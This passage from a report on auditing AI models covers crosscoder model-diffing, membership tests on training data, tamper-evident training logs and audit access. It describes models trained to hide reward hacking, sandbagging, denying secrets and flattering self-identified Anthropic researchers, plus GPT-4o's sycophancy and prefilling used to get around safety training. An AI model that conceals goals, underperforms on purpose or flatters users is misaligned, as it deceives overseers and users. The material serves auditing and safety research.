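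The method in the later paper by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only the text of the reply. It uses prompts for which the two most likely tokens have almost the same probability. Suppose an update raises the score of one of them by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its probability goes from 50% to 50.25%, a change that would take a huge number of samples to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, the same update multiplies its odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the model gives that token practically every time. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable tests, but it needs a low temperature, which users can no longer set on the newest Claude models.

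An auditor interested in priors can use these very sensitive tests to detect that a service has changed, but a different reply to "x" doesn't show which assumption changed, or whether any did. *API-TAIL* (2026) also cites work showing that a provider can fake the patterns that some tests use to recognise a model.

Kaplan's method is closer to what such an auditor needs, because its questions concern particular tendencies and it reports the smallest change it can usually detect. Each model answered every question twice, so the two sets of answers should have differed only by chance. For self-interest, they differed significantly in 2 of 40 cases, the 5% expected by chance. The smallest change the test can usually detect is 2.8 times the standard error. With 30 questions in six wordings each, that was about 3 points for a model that nearly always gave the acceptable answer, and between 8 and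 11 points for one that gave it 63% of the time. Halving those figures would take four times as many questions. In a preliminary run, the average over seven tendencies did not move although two of them had clearly shifted, so a single overall score can hide a changed prior.

### Comparing internal features

Questions find only the changes that someone thought to ask about. In 2024, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a way to look for unexpected ones. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. For the same piece of text it computes one list of feature strengths z and uses it to rebuild the activations of both models:

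old activation ≈ Σ zⱼ · dⱼ(old)

new activation ≈ Σ zⱼ · dⱼ(new)

Each feature has one direction per model. If its direction in the old model has a length of zero, the feature seems to exist only in the new one. A common score is

length in new / (length in old + length in new)

which is 0.5 for a feature that both models use equally and 1 for one that only the new model uses.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this score can mislead. The original crosscoder penalises each feature by its strength times the sum of its two lengths. As in a sparse autoencoder, this penalty can reduce a weak signal to zero. So the score can be 1 for a concept that both models have, if it is strong in the new model and weak in the old. The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into an old-only feature and a new-only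 feature, because the penalty is the same either way.

Minder and colleagues compared the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The original method labelled 3,176 features as belonging only to the chat model, but many were artefacts of the method. A variant called BatchTopK drops the original's sparsity penalty and keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, so splitting a concept into two features uses two places instead of one. Its chat-only features were much more reliable, and included features for false information, personal questions and different reasons to refuse.

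Crosscoders can also miss real differences, because a shared feature helps rebuild both models' activations and training therefore favours shared features. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) found that a standard crosscoder overestimates what two very different models have in common. To counter this, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved some features for each model alone. Comparing Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, they found a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Strengthening the Llama feature made the model assert American superiority, and adjusting the Qwen feature turned censorship of sensitive topics on or off. These features are close to priors about contested subjects, and the method found them without anyone naming the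 subjects in advance. On artificial data with known answers, it found more of the real differences but usually also flagged more shared or meaningless features as differences.

Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, applied the same design to a Qwen model before and after training to use software tools. Amplifying one feature found only in the trained version raised its rate of choosing the right tool by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts. But replacing the trained model's activations with the crosscoders' reconstructions also raised its success rate, from 19% to 50% on average, when a faithful copy would have left it unchanged. The same replacement raised the earlier version's rate from zero to 7%, so some of the skill had ended up in the features labelled as shared.

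A feature can also look new because the text is new. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a check that retrains a sparse autoencoder in stages, changing the model and the text separately. Only features that appear when both have changed probably come from the fine-tuning.

After a comparison finds a candidate difference, the auditor still has to prompt both versions about it, because a feature's strength is not a probability.

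### Rules that change separately from the weights

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe in ordinary language how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI has published dated versions of the Model Spec since 2024, and Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026. Anyone can compare two versions word for word, and a hash of the text identifies a version exactly.

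The companies use these documents to guide training, but the model's weights produce its answers. Editing a document doesn't change a model that is already trained, and new training can change a model while the document stays the same. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o overly sycophantic, although the Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that comparing the two versions' internals might have revealed the problem before release.

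*LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o in the chat interface but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. The study tested how chatbots respond to delusions, so this is not a rate for ordinary use, and it was not designed to measure compliance with the Model Spec. Measuring compliance properly would require turning each rule into a set of questions and putting them to every new model snapshot. The release notes could then list the edition of the Model Spec, the model's ID and settings, and the results for the old and new versions with their margins of error.

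## What an outside auditor can check

Release notes that list a model's settings and test results are the developer's own account. How much of it outsiders can check depends on what the developer lets them see.

| Access | What an auditor can check | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Whether answers fit the prior the developer describes, and whether they have changed | Assumptions that no question brings out |
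| Log-probabilities | Small shifts in probability, and whether a given text looks familiar to the model | How the model reaches those probabilities |
| Weights | Internal activity, the effect of editing it, and whether two copies are identical | Which data and decisions produced the weights |
| Training data and records | What went into the model and who approved it | What the model concluded from the data |

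Auditors usually call access to answers "black-box" and full access to the internals "white-box". "Grey-box" is ambiguous. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it for access to log-probabilities and some internal activity. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to the logs and system prompts held by a company that uses someone else's model. An audit report should therefore list what the auditors could access.

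### Searching for a planted behaviour

The most direct way to test how much access helps auditors is to plant something in a model and ask them to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward scoring, and then to conceal this. Three of four teams found the hidden objective without being told what it was. In an exercise that Taylor and colleagues ran the same year, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

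Four teams are a small sample, and people can't repeat a search once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. Each was a copy of Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which a model had shown it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using a milder method for half of them and a stronger one for the rest.

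The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. With chat alone it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools also needed only text from the model, but they used it in ways that a chat window doesn't allow:

- writing the start of the model's reply and letting it continue (51.6%)
- having the model write the user's next message (53.2%)
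- having the model continue raw text with no chat format (58.0%)

These tools worked only when a second model generated many varied prompts for them. When the agent had to write its own, it did no better than with chat alone.

Tools that read or edited the model's internal activity helped less. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the other groups, they made little difference or made results worse. Steering models towards honesty lowered overall success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models reported faults they didn't have and the agent pursued those false reports. For models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points.

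One planted behaviour depended on an assumption about the user. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers, and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found this by chatting, and no internal tool helped. But when the agent had models with the milder training write the user's messages, they invented users from Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs.

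Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, studied a case even closer to a hidden prior. They trained one version of Gemma 2 9B to answer every question as if the user were a woman, and another as if the user were a man. Both versions were trained to deny knowing the user's gender. Starting the model's reply for it was again among the most effective ways to reveal the secret, and methods that read its internal activity helped less. However, the auditing model had been told that the secret was the user's gender and only had to choose between two answers.

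These experiments show that a developer could help auditors considerably by offering more ways to sample text, without handing over weights. They don't show that access to weights is of little use, because Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often had the right evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. They also don't measure the rate of false positives, because all 56 models had something to find. Narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces, so a prior that a model absorbed gradually in pretraining could be harder to detect.

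### Testing whether a model was trained on a text

An auditor who can see a model's log-probabilities can test whether particular documents were in its training data. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they were trained on, but also to simple or conventional text. The auditor therefore needs to compare the documents with similar ones that the model has not seen.

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, published in November, start from the null hypothesis that the document was not used. They split it into chunks and score each chunk by how predictable the model finds it, giving separate attention to its least predictable tokens. Comparing these scores with those of unused text gives each chunk a p-value. The document's score is the average of cot(πp) over its chunks. Finally, they compare that score with the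 scores of n other documents known to be unused:

p = (1 + number of unused documents that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If two of 99 unused comparison documents score at least as high as the new document, p is 3%. When the null hypothesis is true and the documents are comparable, the new document is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so p is 5% or less at most 5% of the time.

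The score uses the cotangent because a model may have memorized only one passage of a long document. Suppose one of eight chunks has a p-value of 0.001 and the rest have p-values of 0.5. Since cot(0.001π) is about 318 and cot(0.5π) is zero, the document's score, averaged over the eight chunks, is about 40. A document whose eight chunks all have p-values of 0.05 scores only about 6. A plain average of the p-values would reverse the ranking.

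The table shows what share of the documents used in training the test detected, at two rates of false alarms.

| Documents | Training stage | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Pretraining | 15.6% | 23.0% |
| Synthetic web text | Fine-tuning, ten passes | 15.2% | 39.0% |
| Medical questions and answers | Fine-tuning, two passes | 53.5% | 82.1% |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, more than a third of accusations can be false. If a developer used 100 of a publisher's 1,000 papers, for example, the test would flag about 16 of those and 9 of the other 900. To keep the expected share of false accusations to at most q, Niu and colleagues use a standard correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and flags the first r, where r is the largest number for which the r-th p-value is no more than qr/m. With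 q set at 10%, the share of false accusations averaged less than 10% for the scientific papers, but the procedure identified only 11 to 13% of the papers even when the model had been trained on all of them.

It is much easier to show that a developer used some part of a collection. When half of 100 papers had been in the training data, a test comparing all 100 with unused papers detected a difference almost every time.

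The guarantees depend on the unused documents resembling the ones under test in everything except whether the model trained on them. That is hard to arrange for a real model. One benchmark in the study counts books published by 2021 as used and books from 2023 as unused, so a test could detect the age of the prose rather than whether the model trained on them. In the medical data, filling the comparison set with longer answers raised the rate of false accusations above the 10% limit in one condition. The method also needs some documents whose training status the auditor already knows, and token probabilities, which many commercial services don't return.

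Authors can avoid the comparison problem by marking their text before they publish it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) does this with hidden patterns of invisible characters. Each pattern has two parts, and a model fine-tuned on the text tends to produce the second part when given the first. The author receives, for example, 100 patterns, publishes one chosen at random and keeps the other 99 secret. If a model was never trained on the text, the published pattern will rank first among the 100 by chance at most 1% of the time. With 40 to 60 marked documents in a fine-tuning set of 1,000, the test succeeded in about 97% of trials and raised no false alarms, using only the model's answers. But a developer who knows about the marks can remove them with a simple filter, and the tests covered only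 fine-tuning.

Even if the result were certain, an auditor would learn little from it about the model's priors, because the experiments on deleting facts showed that a model can hold a belief even when the documents that state it are left out of its training data.

### Records of training

Developers can answer questions about training data directly if they keep good records. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* proposes keeping a single log throughout a model's life. It covers data sources, licences, filtering rules and dataset versions, along with training code, settings, checkpoints and evaluation results. After release, it also covers incidents, rollbacks, and changes to prompts and sampling settings. The same log records who approved a dataset or waived a rule, on what grounds and with what conditions.

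To make later changes visible, the software stores a hash with each entry:

hash of entry n = SHA-256(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

Suppose someone edits entry 40 to conceal that the developer skipped a safety review. The hash of entry 40 no longer matches its contents. If they recompute it, entry 41 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. But a developer who controls the whole file could recompute every hash from entry 40 onwards, or delete the last few entries and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. An outsider can detect this only with a copy of one of the replaced or deleted hashes, saved before the change. The proposal therefore allows for digital signatures and for registering hashes with an independent timestamping service.

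This protects an entry after someone writes it but doesn't ensure that it is true. A developer could still register one dataset and train on another.

An auditor couldn't learn what a model assumes from its log alone, even if the log were complete and honest. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* acknowledges that a log establishes the order of events, not their causes. An entry might record that a filter removed most discussion of AI from the corpus, but Tice and colleagues had to train and test models to find out how such a filter changes behaviour. Similarly, training on lists of numbers can pass on a preference for owls, but the log would show only the numbers. An auditor can still use the log to identify two versions that differ in one known way and then test both.

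### Proving that the stated data produced the weights

An auditor could check a developer's claim about its training data by repeating the training and comparing the weights. Normally the weights differ even when the claim is true, because processors add numbers in varying orders, which changes the rounding errors. *OPEN-1B* (2026) fixed the order of every operation, so anyone can replay any single training step on ordinary hardware and get exactly the same result. It also released the model with all its data, code and intermediate checkpoints. No single auditor could replay the whole run, but many could each replay some of the steps. *ReplayAudit* (2026) achieved exact replay when fine-tuning larger models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, over runs of 300 steps. It also found that a record has to identify the base model, since otherwise a developer could substitute another unnoticed.

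Replaying the whole training run takes as much compute as the original training. On very small networks, *SciCheck* (2026), which includes a full reference run, took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as retraining.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, reduce the cost by checking a random sample of steps. While the model trains, a program records a hash of each batch of data and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after each step. It then repeats about 1% of the steps to see whether the recorded data really lead from one fingerprint to the next. If a developer falsifies k steps and the program checks each step with probability c, the chance that they all escape the check is

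(1 − c)^k

With c = 1%, a single false step escapes detection 99% of the time, 100 false steps all escape 37% of the time, and 460 all escape about 1% of the time. Sampling is therefore good at detecting a large undeclared dataset but will usually miss a few carefully chosen examples. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection at the levels earlier research found necessary to poison a model.

In the largest test, on a model with 2 billion parameters, keeping the records slowed training by at most 19%, which is acceptable for many open models. The weak point is that the recording program runs on the developer's own machines. Its code is scrambled to prevent tampering, but the practical version of the system assumes that the developer can't forge the program's behaviour, which is a strong assumption for a large AI company with a reason to cheat.

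Zero-knowledge proofs don't need this assumption. They use cryptography to show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs. In principle, a developer could prove that secret data produced secret weights, but every training step adds to the proof. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that took about 15 minutes per step on VGG-11, a small image network. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

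Liang and colleagues therefore leave out the training and prove how the finished model performs. The developer first sends a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. The auditor chooses the test texts only after receiving it, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then computes the model's score on those texts and proves that the committed weights produced it. For the parts of the calculation that the prototype covers, a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second.

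A proof of a secret model's scores could be more useful for auditing priors than a proof of training. The scores can be log-probabilities, so an auditor could learn how much probability the model assigns to each possible answer and know that the numbers came from one fixed set of weights. The proof applies to a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, which might behave slightly differently from the original. It also doesn't show that customers are using the same model.

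### What the law requires

Two laws require developers to publish information about their training data, but not the data itself. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using a template from the EU's AI Office. Under the act as adopted in 2024, this requirement applies to new models from 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Open-source models are exempt from some of the act's documentation requirements but not from this one. From 2 August 2026, the European Commission can fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

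California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets, including where the data came from, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The law sets no penalty of its own, and it exempts systems whose only purpose is security or flying aircraft, as well as national security systems available only to federal bodies.

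Li and colleagues doubt that the EU summaries will be detailed enough for authors to enforce their rights. The summaries are even less suited to studying priors, because a statement that a model learned from public web pages and synthetic text fits almost any set of assumptions. But if a developer states that it did not use a certain collection, an auditor could run a membership test on that collection, which could produce evidence against the claim.

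### How much access to give

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing more isn't enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want independent auditors to examine those details in private and publish their conclusions, as financial auditors do. They define four levels of assurance. They recommend that frontier developers in general meet the first, which matches the best current practice, and that the leading companies soon reach the second, at which auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

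Secrecy is useful because stolen weights can't be recovered and a detailed recipe for training data would help competitors. But developers also have a less respectable reason to keep their data private, since disclosure can lead to lawsuits. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one over its use of about 500,000 books. Audits under confidentiality agreements could protect trade secrets without letting companies hide what data they used.

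Some of the security risk is avoidable too. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes a way for auditors to run any test they like on a model without being able to copy its weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises.

Privacy is harder to protect, because the same test can help both an auditor and an intruder. The method that detected 82% of the medical records used in fine-tuning could help a regulator prove that a company had trained on them without permission. It could also help a stranger who already has a copy of someone's record confirm that it came from a particular clinic's data. Similarly, starting a model's reply for it exposes hidden assumptions, but is also a common way to get around safety training. These risks are good reasons to restrict such access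 to vetted auditors, but much weaker reasons to deny it to everyone, since an auditor limited to ordinary chat missed almost two thirds of the behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues had planted.
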